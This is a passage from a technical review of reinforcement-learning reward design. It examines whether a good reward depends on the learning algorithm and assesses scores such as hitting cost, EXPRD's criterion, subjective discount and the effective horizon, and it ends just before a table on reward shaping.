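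If reward quality and noise are both normally distributed, two learners that agree perfectly would produce a τ of 0.11 only if noise made up about 83% of the variation in the ten-run averages. That seems like a lot, but the published repeats can't rule it out. Training the same learner twice on the whole list and calculating τ between the two rankings would test this. The repeats don't provide that figure because they cover only selected rewards.

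The low values of τ in the table mean that the learners disagreed about which rewards work, that nearly all of the rewards worked or nearly all failed, or that ten runs often misclassified a reward as working or failing. Noise among rewards of similar quality is not enough to explain such low values. If two learners agreed on which rewards work and which fail, but ordered the rewards within each group at random, τ would be about 0.5 with half of the rewards in each group, and 0.18 even with 90% in one group.

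The comparisons between discount factors have another problem, because γ can change which policy is optimal. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] scored between 91,000 and 107,000 at γ = 0.99 but between 2,000 and 18,000 at γ = 0.5. Under this reward, an agent that drinks loses an extra 0.05 per step until it eats. At γ = 0.5, a meal five steps away counts for only about 3% of its value, so the optimal policy is never to drink. The low score therefore reflects a change in the task rather than slow learning. Step size does not affect the optimal policy, so the τ of 0.11 between step sizes is better evidence about informativeness.

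Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task. They also compared the algorithms using only one setting of each. Since changing the step size of Q-learning changes the rankings about as much as changing the algorithm does, other settings might have produced quite different values for the six pairs. There is contrary evidence across tasks for PPO and DQN, since environments that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. But that evidence is about ranking environments, which is different from ranking rewards within one environment.

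### Thirty experts designing rewards

The 107 rewards come from a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents received a bonus. The first 12 worked on a 6-by-6 grid and the rest on a 4-by-4 grid. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Almost all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone.

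Booth and colleagues define a reward as overfit to a learner if some other reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of learners. For the experts, they used a simpler test. They retrained DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings on every reward that an expert had tried, and counted the expert's final choice as overfit if a discarded reward beat it by more than 20,000 with at least one algorithm. The final choice counted as overfit for 15 of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. One of them discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

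The test easily classifies an expert as overfitting. An expert with four rewards has three discarded ones, and each is tested with three algorithms, giving nine chances to exceed the threshold. The threshold of 20,000 is also small compared with the noise. With DDQN, the average for one reward was about 93,000 lower over the next thirty runs than over the first ten. A stricter version of the test in the appendix compares averages over all three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 experts overfit.

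Many experts made the more basic mistake of writing a reward that defined the wrong task. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward that was valid in the hardest layout. Most chose the four numbers by how good each state seemed in itself, without working out what an agent could earn by staying in it. This error doesn't depend on the learner, and a learner-agnostic score can catch it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such score, which is Kendall's τ-b between a person's ranking of some sample behaviours and the ranking implied by the reward. In a study of 11 practitioners on Hungry Thirsty, access to this score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked rewards that led to good policies. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, which they count as an advantage. But this means the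 score cannot distinguish a shaping reward that speeds up a learner from one that misleads it.

### The optimal reward problem

Hungry Thirsty comes from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, who asked which reward a designer should give an agent so that it does best on the designer's own measure. They searched through many rewards, and for a version of the task without episodes they found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] did best. This is now known as the optimal reward problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, give a compact statement of it. Let E be the environment, 𝒜 the training algorithm and F the measure of success, which is the true reward. The best reward is

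R* = argmax F(𝒜(E, R))

with the maximum taken over the candidate rewards R. The algorithm is part of the formula, so a reward can be optimal only for a particular learner.

The argument for including it is that real agents are limited. An agent that could compute the best policy for any reward would do best with the true reward. For agents that can't, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, cite earlier demonstrations that the designer can benefit from giving the agent a goal different from the designer's own. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls such agents bounded, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe a good reward as mitigating the agent's limited computing resources. A reward that makes up for a limitation may be useless to an agent without that limitation. On the three-state chain, an agent with a planning depth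 of 1 needs the shaped reward to choose correctly in s1, while one with a depth of 3 does equally well without it.

This shows that the best reward can depend on the agent, a weaker claim than the one Booth and colleagues set out to test. The definition would still hold if the same reward were best for every practical algorithm.

### Rewards that carry over to other agents

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce rewards and reported that these rewards also helped kinds of agents that were not used to train the network.

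Their method simulates whole training runs, called lifetimes. An agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and a task drawn from some distribution. It updates its policy by policy gradient, using only the rewards from the network. The network is trained to maximise the true reward that the agent collects over the whole lifetime. Because each policy update is a differentiable function of the rewards, the method can calculate how a small change in the network's parameters would change the agent's later behaviour, and adjust the parameters accordingly. Tracing this effect through thousands of updates is infeasible, so the calculation stops after a fixed number of them and a second network estimates the true reward still to come. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible goal that stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. A useful reward for this task encourages the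 agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and to go straight back to it in later episodes.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fact that a reward encodes what to aim for, so a new agent can work out its own way of getting there. A policy encodes how to act, and it stops working if, for example, the environment's dynamics change. In their experiments, methods that transferred policies did not generalise well to such changes.

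This result is compatible with the low values of τ. Zheng and colleagues compared their rewards with other ways of passing on knowledge, and a reward can outperform those methods for two different agents without being the best reward for either. Contradicting Booth and colleagues would have required training both agents on many rewards and finding similar rankings of those rewards.

The network takes the agent's entire history as input, including past episodes, so the reward for entering a cell can fall once the agent has been there, whereas a fixed reward like [a, b, c, d] stays the same as the agent progresses. Some of the transfer may occur because the network's rewards respond to the individual agent. Training on many random starting policies also favours rewards that work for more than one learner, though all of those learners used the same update rule.

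### Later tests with several algorithms

*Neighborhood selection* is the problem of choosing which kind of change to try next when a program improves a solution, such as a delivery route, step by step. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) compares learners on this problem under two rewards, one based on improvements on a logarithmic scale and one designed to encourage rapid improvement. Two bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each choice without tracking states, always did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with the other, on the travelling salesman problem and on a pickup-and-delivery problem with time windows. Neither reward was consistently better for PPO or DDQN. On the pickup-and-delivery problem, the logarithmic reward was worse for DDQN, which came last with it but did about as well as most other methods with the rapid-improvement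 reward.

The two rewards also made less difference to PPO than to DDQN. The paper attributes this to how each algorithm chooses actions. DDQN acts directly on the values it learns from the reward, while PPO uses its learned values only to guide the training of a separate policy. The results confirm a reversal on a practical task, but they cover only one pair of rewards on each problem, so they do not show how common reversals are.

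Tuning experiments show in more detail which parts of a reward depend on the learner. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on LunarLander, where a probe has to land quickly on a platform. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for distance, velocity, tilt and contact with the ground. They varied one weight and one hyperparameter at a time, with 100 values of each and ten runs per combination. The best weight for distance changed a lot with the hyperparameters, the best weight for velocity changed less, and the best weight for tilt hardly changed and was mostly near zero. For some weights, training went badly whatever the value of the hyperparameter. So a learner-agnostic score could be used to make some choices in this reward, such as the weight for tilt, but not to choose the weight for distance.

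Dierkes and colleagues then used an automatic search to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both, for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), another actor-critic method. The table gives median results for LunarLander and Humanoid. Lower is better in LunarLander because the goal is to land quickly, while in Humanoid a simulated robot has to walk as far as possible.

| Task and algorithm | No tuning | Reward only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
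|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |

On both tasks, tuning only the reward helped SAC more than tuning only the hyperparameters, and the reverse was true for PPO. Part of SAC's gain on Humanoid may come from the reward's overall scale, which Dierkes and colleagues tuned only for SAC because SAC is especially sensitive to it. The experiments measured performance after training, not speed, and didn't train PPO on the rewards that were best for SAC. The results do support a warning from Booth and colleagues about automated design, which usually settles on a reward first and then tunes everything else. For PPO on LunarLander, tuning both together gave the best result, and tuning only the reward did slightly worse than tuning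 nothing.

Current systems that use language models to write rewards still select them with one training algorithm. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the baseline system EUREKA generates 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds and evaluates each one by training an agent on it, for a total of 80 training runs. The selected reward has therefore been tested only with the algorithm used in those runs.

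## Scores computed from the reward and the environment alone

A score that needs only the reward and a description of the environment would make EUREKA's 80 training runs unnecessary. This section considers maximum expected hitting cost, the paired measures action gap and subjective discount, and the criterion behind the design method EXPRD. All require the environment's transition probabilities, so they suit a designer who already knows the task well.

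### Maximum expected hitting cost

In *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, Dai and Walter (2019) study a setting with no episodes and no discounting. The agent acts forever, and the aim is a high average reward per step. An algorithm's regret after T steps is T times the best possible average reward, minus the reward it has collected. Low regret means the algorithm found good behaviour early.

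UCRL2, an algorithm for this setting, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, with a margin of error for each. It then assumes the most favourable environment that those margins allow and follows the best policy for it. The agent does well if the assumption is right and otherwise gains data that corrects the estimate.

The original regret bound for UCRL2 contains the diameter D of the environment. To find D, take the fastest policy for travelling from one state to another, count its expected steps, and repeat this for every pair of states. D is the largest of these numbers. It ignores the rewards completely, so two rewards for the same environment always get the same bound. Dai and Walter replace the count of steps with a cost. If r_max is the highest reward the environment can pay, each step costs r_max − r_t, the amount by which the reward falls short of it.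 The maximum expected hitting cost is

κ = max over s, s' of min over π of E[ Σ (r_max − r_t) ]

where the sum runs over the steps until the agent, starting in s and following π, first reaches s'.

This cost limits how far UCRL2's optimism can mislead it. Suppose that in the optimistic model s' looked better than s by more than κ. An agent in s could then travel to s', lose at most κ on the way, and collect everything that s' promises, so s would be worth more than the model implied. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most κ. With S states, A actions and probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

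regret ≤ 34 · max(1, κ) · S · √(A T log(T/δ))

A reward with a lower κ has a lower bound, and in this sense Dai and Walter call it more informative.

Their example has two states, and r_max is 1. Every action in s1 gives reward 1 − α, and every action in s2 gives 1 − β. In both states, action a1 keeps the agent where it is, and a2 moves it to the other state with probability ε. Let α = 0.11, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The best policy is to get to s2 and stay there, but an agent can't tell this from the immediate rewards, because both actions in a state give the same reward. Moving takes 20 steps on average, so the expected total shortfall from r_max is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 going from s1 to s2 and 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 going back. κ is the larger of the two, 2.2.

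Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. With Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 0.1, the average immediate reward in s1 becomes 0.895 for trying to move and 0.89 for staying. In s2, it becomes 0.9 for staying and 0.895 for trying to move. The better action now has the higher immediate reward in both states. Shaping lowers the cost of the trip to s2 by 0.1 and raises the cost of the trip back by 0.1, so both trips now have a cost of 2.1, and κ falls from 2.2 to 2.1.

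No other potential can do better here, because the round trip has a total cost of 4.2 under every potential. Shaping only moves cost from one direction to the other, so at best it splits the cost evenly. Dai and Walter use this idea to prove that shaping can at most halve or double κ in any environment where κ is finite and the best average reward is below r_max. A second bound, on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, grows roughly with κ², so shaping can change it by a factor of about four.

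The theorem holds only if the shaped rewards stay between 0 and r_max, because UCRL2 must be given that range in advance. Dai and Walter concede that someone who picks a potential without knowing the original rewards may break this condition. The score also depends on r_max. If the learner were told that rewards could go up to 2, κ for the unshaped example would be 20 × 1.11 = 22.2, even though no reward had changed.

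κ is a weak guide even to UCRL2, because it enters through an upper bound that can be very loose. An agent that never leaves s1 loses 0.01 per step in the example. With δ = 0.05, the bound above exceeds that agent's regret for roughly the first 12 billion steps. A 5% reduction in such a bound reveals little about how soon UCRL2 will find s2. Dai and Walter's paper is theoretical and reports no training runs that would settle the matter.

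The factor of two is clearly wrong for other learners. On a chain of 50 states, a Q-learner whose values start at zero needs dozens fewer trips to the goal when the reward is shaped with the optimal values. Dai and Walter acknowledge that their result most directly concerns algorithms whose regret scales with κ, and that shaping might matter more in discounted tasks or for a learner such as Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration.

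### A lead at several planning depths

The most direct way to score what shaping does for that Q-learner is to measure how far ahead an agent must look before the right action has the highest value. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, uses this idea in EXPRD, a method that designs rewards for a teacher who already knows an optimal policy. EXPRD searches for the most informative reward that is nonzero in only a few states, so that people can understand it.

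Let Q_h(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s and then following the target policy π† for h more steps. The lead of the target action over a is

δ_h(s,a) = Q_h(s, π†(s)) − Q_h(s,a)

With h = 0, only the immediate reward counts. (h here is one less than the planning depth as counted on the three-state chain, so h = 1 corresponds to a depth of 2.) The informativeness of a reward R is

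I(R) = Σ ℓ(δ_h(s,a))

with the sum taken over the chosen target policies, a set H of values of h, all states, and all actions that are not optimal in the state. The function ℓ can be any concave function that never decreases. In their experiments Devidze and colleagues use

ℓ(δ) = −max(0, δ*(s,a) − δ)

where δ*(s,a) is the lead that the optimal action has under the original reward when all future rewards count. A reward loses points wherever the lead at some h falls short of this long-run lead, and it gains nothing for exceeding it. The highest possible score is 0. Shaping with the optimal values always reaches it, because it makes the lead equal to δ* at every h.

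The experiments use H = {1, 4, 8, 16, 32}. On the three-state chain, the original reward falls short only from s1 with h = 1, where neither going right nor staying earns anything, so the lead is 0 instead of 0.081. The original reward therefore scores −0.081 and the shaped one scores 0. If H left out 1, both would score 0. That tie would be correct for an agent that already looks three steps ahead, since it does equally well with either reward. The choice of H is therefore an assumption about how far ahead the learner looks.

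The weights have a questionable effect on long tasks. In a similar chain, a state 50 moves from the goal has a long-run lead of only 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0006, so the original reward loses at most that much there for each value of h. But a Q-learner trained on the original reward, with its values initialized to zero, learns this state last.

The score's dependence on scale is a more serious problem. Halving the shaped rewards on the three-state chain makes every lead half of what the formula requires. The three states then fall short by 0.0405, 0.045 and 0.05 at each of the five values of h, which gives a score of −0.68, far below the original reward's −0.081. But a tabular Q-learner that starts from zero and explores ε-greedily makes exactly the same choices with the halved rewards as with the full ones. EXPRD avoids the problem because it admits only rewards whose long-run lead in each state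 is at least the smallest such lead under the original reward. Anyone who used I to compare rewards from other sources would have to fix their scale first.

Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on a version of ROOM with a slip probability of 0.1 and a limit of 50 steps. They trained a Q-learner with a step size of 0.5 on eight rewards, with 40 runs for each. The table lists each reward's score, computed with a normalised form of I, and the number of episodes the learner needed to reach 25% and 95% of the total expected reward.

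| Training reward | Score | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the optimal values | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| EXPRD, no limit on states | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| EXPRD, five states chosen by the method | −0.0709 | 37 | 822 |
| Shaping with the values of the hand-made reward | −0.0797 | 35 | 146 |
| EXPRD, three states chosen by the method | −0.0842 | 177 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five states chosen by hand | −0.1070 | 49 | 14,252 |
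| Hand-made reward in the same five states | −0.1122 | 1,010 | never |
| Original reward | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 20,570 |

The score orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly, judged by the last column, ties one and gets two wrong. This is a good result, but the range from 15 to more than 20,000 episodes makes many of the comparisons easy. EXPRD had also produced four of the eight rewards by maximising this criterion. In one of the errors, the hand-made reward, which gives +1 for an optimal action and −1 for others in five important cells, outscores the original reward even though it makes a wrong policy optimal and the agent never learns the task. The score I measures only how clearly a reward favours the target actions over the chosen horizons, and EXPRD relies on a separate constraint to rule out rewards with the wrong optimum.

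In the other test, an agent on a line must pick up a key before going to the goal. The space is continuous, so Devidze and colleagues designed the rewards on a simplified version with 40 states and then applied them to the full task. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but learned well from the shaped reward and both EXPRD rewards. It again used Q-learning, the only learning algorithm Devidze and colleagues tested.

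The ROOM table would be seriously misleading for REINFORCE because it puts shaping with the optimal values at the top and the original reward at the bottom, even though both give REINFORCE the same expected update as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. A later criterion from the same group, I_h, takes the learner's current policy into account.

### Action gap and subjective discount

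EXPRD compares actions over a fixed number of steps. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, vary the discount factor instead. An agent with a low discount factor cares mostly about the near future, and algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster when the discount factor is low. The environment fixes the discount factor at γ, but under some rewards the target policy would also be optimal at smaller values. The subjective discount of a reward is the smallest γ̃ for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to γ. A low subjective discount means that the target policy is optimal even for a short-sighted agent.

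The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A large gap leaves more room for error in the learner's estimates. The relevant gap for a reward as a whole is the smallest one across states.

Sowerby and colleagues tested whether subjective discount predicts learning speed in a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where the agent slips sideways on 20% of its moves. They generated about 10 million random rewards between −1 and 1, of which 5,000 (0.05%) made the target policy optimal. They trained a Q-learner on each of these 5,000 and measured its learning speed by counting the steps at which its preferred action matched the target policy. Speeds varied widely, and rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning, though the relationship was not perfect.

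Random search found no reward with a subjective discount below about 0.55, so Sowerby and colleagues turned to linear programming, which suits the problem because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. For a given γ̃, the program finds rewards between −1 and 1 that maximise δ, the minimum margin by which the target action's value exceeds that of every other action in every state, under both γ and γ̃. Repeating this for lower and lower γ̃ brings the subjective discount on the grid down to almost 0. The resulting reward gave −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Over 100,000 steps, the Q-learner preferred the correct action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 times for the standard reward of −0.04, 1 and −1.

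However, among the rewards from the program, the one that led to the fastest learning had an intermediate subjective discount. A ranking by subjective discount alone would therefore not put it first. Sowerby and colleagues suspect an effect similar to regularisation, in which a moderately short horizon protects the learner from errors in its estimates.

Sowerby and colleagues also ran tests on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent moves left or right. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere makes moving right optimal at any positive discount factor. Taken literally, the definition of subjective discount would therefore give this reward a value of practically 0, the best possible, which is absurd. They prevent this by requiring an action gap of at least 0.01. The goal reward has a gap of only 0.0024 in the farthest state, so it has no valid subjective discount. The threshold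 of 0.01 and the reward range from −1 to 1 are conventions, but they determine how this reward ranks.

A reward of −1 per step has a gap of 0.0485 and a subjective discount of 0.925. Adding 1 at the goal changes these to 0.0509 and 0.924. Both rewards led to much faster learning than the goal reward, which is consistent with these scores. Sowerby and colleagues attribute this to the systematic exploration that a penalty per step produces in a Q-learner whose values start at zero. They cite Koenig and Simmons (1993), who found that such a learner needs time at most proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

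That explanation depends on the starting values. If V is the optimal value of a state under the goal reward, its value under the penalty is 20V − 20. The multiplication by 20 accounts for the whole difference in action gap, but it has no effect on a tabular Q-learner that starts from zero. The downward shift of 20 helps the learner by acting like an optimistic starting table. If the Q-values start at −20 instead, a learner with ε-greedy exploration makes the same choices under the penalty as a zero-start learner makes under the goal reward, including the long blind search. Changing the starting values leaves the action gap at 0.0485 and the subjective discount at 0.925.

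The scores match learning speed better for other rewards on the chain. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along it, one every three states. When the reward was −0.7 at each subgoal and −1 in other states, the subjective discount was about 0.95, no lower than γ, and learning was slower than with the combined goal reward and step penalty. With subgoal rewards from the linear program, which rose towards the goal, the subjective discount fell to 0.823 and learning became significantly faster. With a separate reward for every state, the subjective discount fell to 0.213. Another reward that was nonzero in every state but had an action gap near 0 did much worse, so frequent rewards are not enough for fast learning.

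Booth and colleagues object that fast learning may depend on the pairing of a reward with an algorithm, not on the reward alone. The experiments of Sowerby and colleagues cannot answer this, because all their published results come from Q-learning. They say that preliminary results with R-max, which learns a model of the environment and treats unexplored parts of it as highly rewarding, suggest their findings are general, but they give no figures. R-max also adds little breadth, because the penalty helps a Q-learner whose values start at zero in much the same way, by making it optimistic about what it has not tried. A policy-gradient learner does not have this optimism.

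### Measures of whether two rewards agree

Distances between rewards, such as EPIC and STARC, can also be computed without a learner. Both convert each reward to a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels, and remove differences of scale before comparing the results. A reward is therefore at distance zero from every shaped copy and every positive multiple of itself.

Giving distance zero to rewards that differ only by potential shaping is sensible when the question is whether two rewards define the same task. But it makes the distances useless for ranking rewards by learning speed, because the rewards we most need to rank all tie. In ROOM, the distance between the original reward and the one shaped with the optimal values is zero, although the Q-learner needed 20,570 episodes with the original and 15 with the shaped one. The distance is still zero if the potential changes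 sign, so that wrong steps earn more than right ones. Muslimani and colleagues also note that distances such as EPIC require a correct reward to compare against, which a designer may not have.

Their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, avoids this. It is the τ-b score from the Hungry Thirsty study, which needs only a person's ranking of sample behaviours. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite order. If X pairs are tied only under the reward and Y only in the person's ranking, the coefficient is

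(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Suppose a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with people's preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

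The coefficient can distinguish two rewards that share an optimal policy but rank worse behaviours differently, unlike a test that only checks whether the optimal policy is right. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

The coefficient helped practitioners pick better rewards in that study, so a measure of agreement can predict learning results when the candidate rewards encourage different behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues judged each reward by how much true reward its agents collected, both at the end of training and over the whole learning curve. They averaged this over 54 learners, combining Q-learning, Sarsa and expected Sarsa with six step sizes and three exploration rates, which guards against favouring a reward that happens to suit one setting. But all 54 learn action values in tables,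 so the study doesn't show whether the same rewards would work best for policy-gradient methods.

### The learner that each score assumes

The scores for learning speed omit the actual learner, but each needs a substitute for it. The meaning of κ comes from a regret bound for algorithms that explore by optimism. EXPRD's criterion uses a list of horizons. The subjective discount uses a threshold for the action gap, and its success on the 60-state chain also depends on starting the Q-table at zero. The effective horizon explicitly substitutes a random policy for the learner.

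These assumptions are strong enough to make the scores contradict each other, even in Dai and Walter's two-state environment. An attempt to move between the states succeeds with probability 0.05, so moving takes 20 steps on average. State s2 gives 0.01 more reward per step than s1, so being in s2 is worth 0.2 more in the long run. The better action in either state therefore has a long-run lead of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The table shows how the potential of s2 affects κ and the lead in immediate reward.

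| Φ(s2) | Cost from s1 to s2 | Cost from s2 to s1 | κ | Immediate lead of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

All of these rewards stay between 0 and 1 and have the same optimal policy. A potential of 0.2 corresponds to shaping with the optimal values. Without discounting, EXPRD's criterion gives it the top score of 0, but κ is no better than with no shaping, because the two directions have only swapped costs. EXPRD's criterion also gives the top score to a potential of 1, which has the worst κ of the four.

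Both calculations are correct. An agent that compares only immediate rewards finds the better action more easily when that action's reward is higher by 0.05, especially if the rewards are noisy. UCRL2 plans ahead with its own model, so it does not need that lead, and a large potential widens the range of values it can optimistically assign to the two states. A designer choosing between the potentials 0.1 and 1 would need to know which kind of agent will train on the reward.

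## Scores that use a random policy in place of the learner

The effective horizon replaces the learner with a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, derived it from a pattern they found in BRIDGE, their collection of 155 deterministic tasks. The tasks come from Atari games, Procgen (computer-generated game levels) and MiniGrid (small grid worlds). For each task they listed every transition and every state, sometimes tens of millions of them. They could then calculate the random policy's exact Q-values, which are the average returns from each action when all later actions are random.

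In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent that always picks the action with the highest value under the random policy behaves optimally. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. So in most of the tasks PPO solved, random play earns more on average after a good move than after a bad one, and an agent could find an optimal policy from that difference alone.

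### GORP and the effective horizon

The score is the cost of a simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy). GORP has two settings, k and m, and it builds a list of actions, one for each of the T steps of an episode. A fixed list is enough because the tasks are deterministic and always start in the same state. To choose the action for step i, GORP does the following:

1. It goes through every possible sequence of k actions. If the agent has A actions, there are A^k sequences.
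2. For each sequence it plays m episodes. Each episode begins with the actions already on the list, continues with the sequence and ends with random actions.
3. It averages the return from step i onwards over the m episodes.
4. It adds the first action of the best sequence to the list.

GORP makes T choices, and each choice takes A^k × m episodes of T steps. The total is T²A^k m steps, or T² × A^(k + log_A m). Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with a given k (m_k is infinite if no m is enough). The effective horizon is

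H = min over k of [ k + log_A(m_k) ]

so at its best settings GORP needs T²A^H steps. If an agent has four actions, and looking one step ahead with 64 episodes per action is the cheapest setting that works, then H = 1 + 3 = 4. GORP only compares averages, so multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves H unchanged. EXPRD's criterion lacks this property.

### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

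Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the score with three rewards for the same kind of task. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each step offers two actions, only one of them is right, and a single mistake rules out any further reward.

Under a sparse reward, the agent earns 1 if all ten actions are right and 0 otherwise. After a right first action, random play completes the sequence about once in 512 attempts, so GORP needs hundreds of episodes to choose that action reliably. Searching further ahead doesn't reduce the total, because each extra step doubles the number of sequences and halves the episodes needed for each. H is therefore about 10, the full length of the episode.

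Under a dense reward, the agent earns 1 for each correct action until its first mistake. An episode therefore returns at least 1 if its first action is correct and 0 otherwise. One episode per action is enough to identify the correct first action, so H = 1.

Delaying the reward until the end of the episode doesn't change its total. GORP uses only totals, so it chooses the same actions and H is still 1.

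The effective planning window, a rival score that Laidlaw and colleagues adapt from earlier work, treats the delayed reward differently by ignoring everything that happens after the search. The window W is the smallest number of steps an agent can look ahead and still act optimally by maximising only the reward within those steps, so it equals the planning depth the task requires.

| Reward | Effective horizon H | Effective planning window W |
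|---|---|---|
| Sparse | about 10 | 10 |
| Dense | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 1 | 10 |

A tabular Q-learner that starts from zero finds the delayed reward harder to learn from than the dense one, because the delayed reward has to spread back through the table. REINFORCE gets the same information about the first action from both.

### Predicting which environments are hard

To test the scores, Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on all 155 tasks, with two settings and five runs per setting, and recorded how many steps each needed to find an optimal policy. PPO found one in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each prediction and the learning times in the tasks the algorithm solved. Spearman's correlation ranges from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ, but its values are usually larger for the same pair of rankings.

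| Prediction based on | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Episodes a random policy needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| States × actions × T | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| The other algorithm's learning time | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon predicts PPO's learning times about as well as DQN's results do, and it predicts DQN's learning times about as well as PPO's results do. This is the best evidence for any learner-agnostic score. If both sets of learning times were normally distributed on some scale, a Spearman correlation of 0.77 would correspond to a Kendall's τ of about 0.57, far above any value Booth and colleagues found for rewards.

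PPO and DQN work differently from GORP, so to help explain the match, Laidlaw and colleagues analyse two intermediate algorithms. One estimates a policy gradient from random episodes, as REINFORCE would at the start of training, and the other fits Q-values to random episodes with a method like DQN's. For both, they prove limits on learning time that involve essentially the same quantity as their limit for GORP. The proofs do not extend to PPO and DQN, which explore with policies that keep changing and use neural networks to generalise between states.

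Generalisation matters in Pong, for example. For the first 30 steps of the game, the effective horizon predicts about 5 billion steps of training, and GORP actually needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rounds, while GORP learns every step separately.

The random policy also stands in for learners that explore by chance. For example, suppose an agent has 20 moves to cross a corridor of 20 cells, with two actions to choose from, and any wrong move sends it back to the start. If the only reward is at the far end, H is about 20, which implies roughly 400 million steps. R-MAX, which explores deliberately, needs at most about 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps, a limit that does not depend on the reward.

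The effective horizon also takes a lot of computation. Building and analysing the full table of states took up to five days on as many as 128 processor threads, while training PPO or DQN on a task usually took two to eight hours. A designer could instead run GORP, which needs no table but still requires playing many episodes under each candidate reward.

### Tasks with random transitions

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extend the score to tasks where the same action can have different results. They start from the random policy's Q-values and replace the first k − 1 random actions after each choice with the best ones. The k-gap, Δ_k, is then the smallest difference between the best and second-best action at any step in any state, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The new score is

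H̄ = min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δ_k²) ]

counting only values of k for which the resulting choices are optimal. With four actions and a gap of 0.01 at k = 1, this gives 1 + 6.6 = 7.6. Halving the gap adds 1 to the score, because telling the actions apart takes four times as many episodes. The gap resembles the action gap of Sowerby and colleagues, but for k = 1 it assumes random behaviour after the choice instead of optimal behaviour.

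SQIRL, which replaces GORP, collects random episodes and trains a neural network to predict returns from them. It was tested on versions of the BRIDGE tasks in which each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of the tasks where both failed. This answers the objection that the GORP results depended on deterministic tasks and on learning without a network. However, the results are still evidence about which environments are hard, not about which rewards are best for a given environment.

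### Predicting the effect of shaping

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effect of rewards separately, with 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. They used three potentials: the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent has picked up. For each version, they compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change. The typical error in the table is the median factor by which the two differ.

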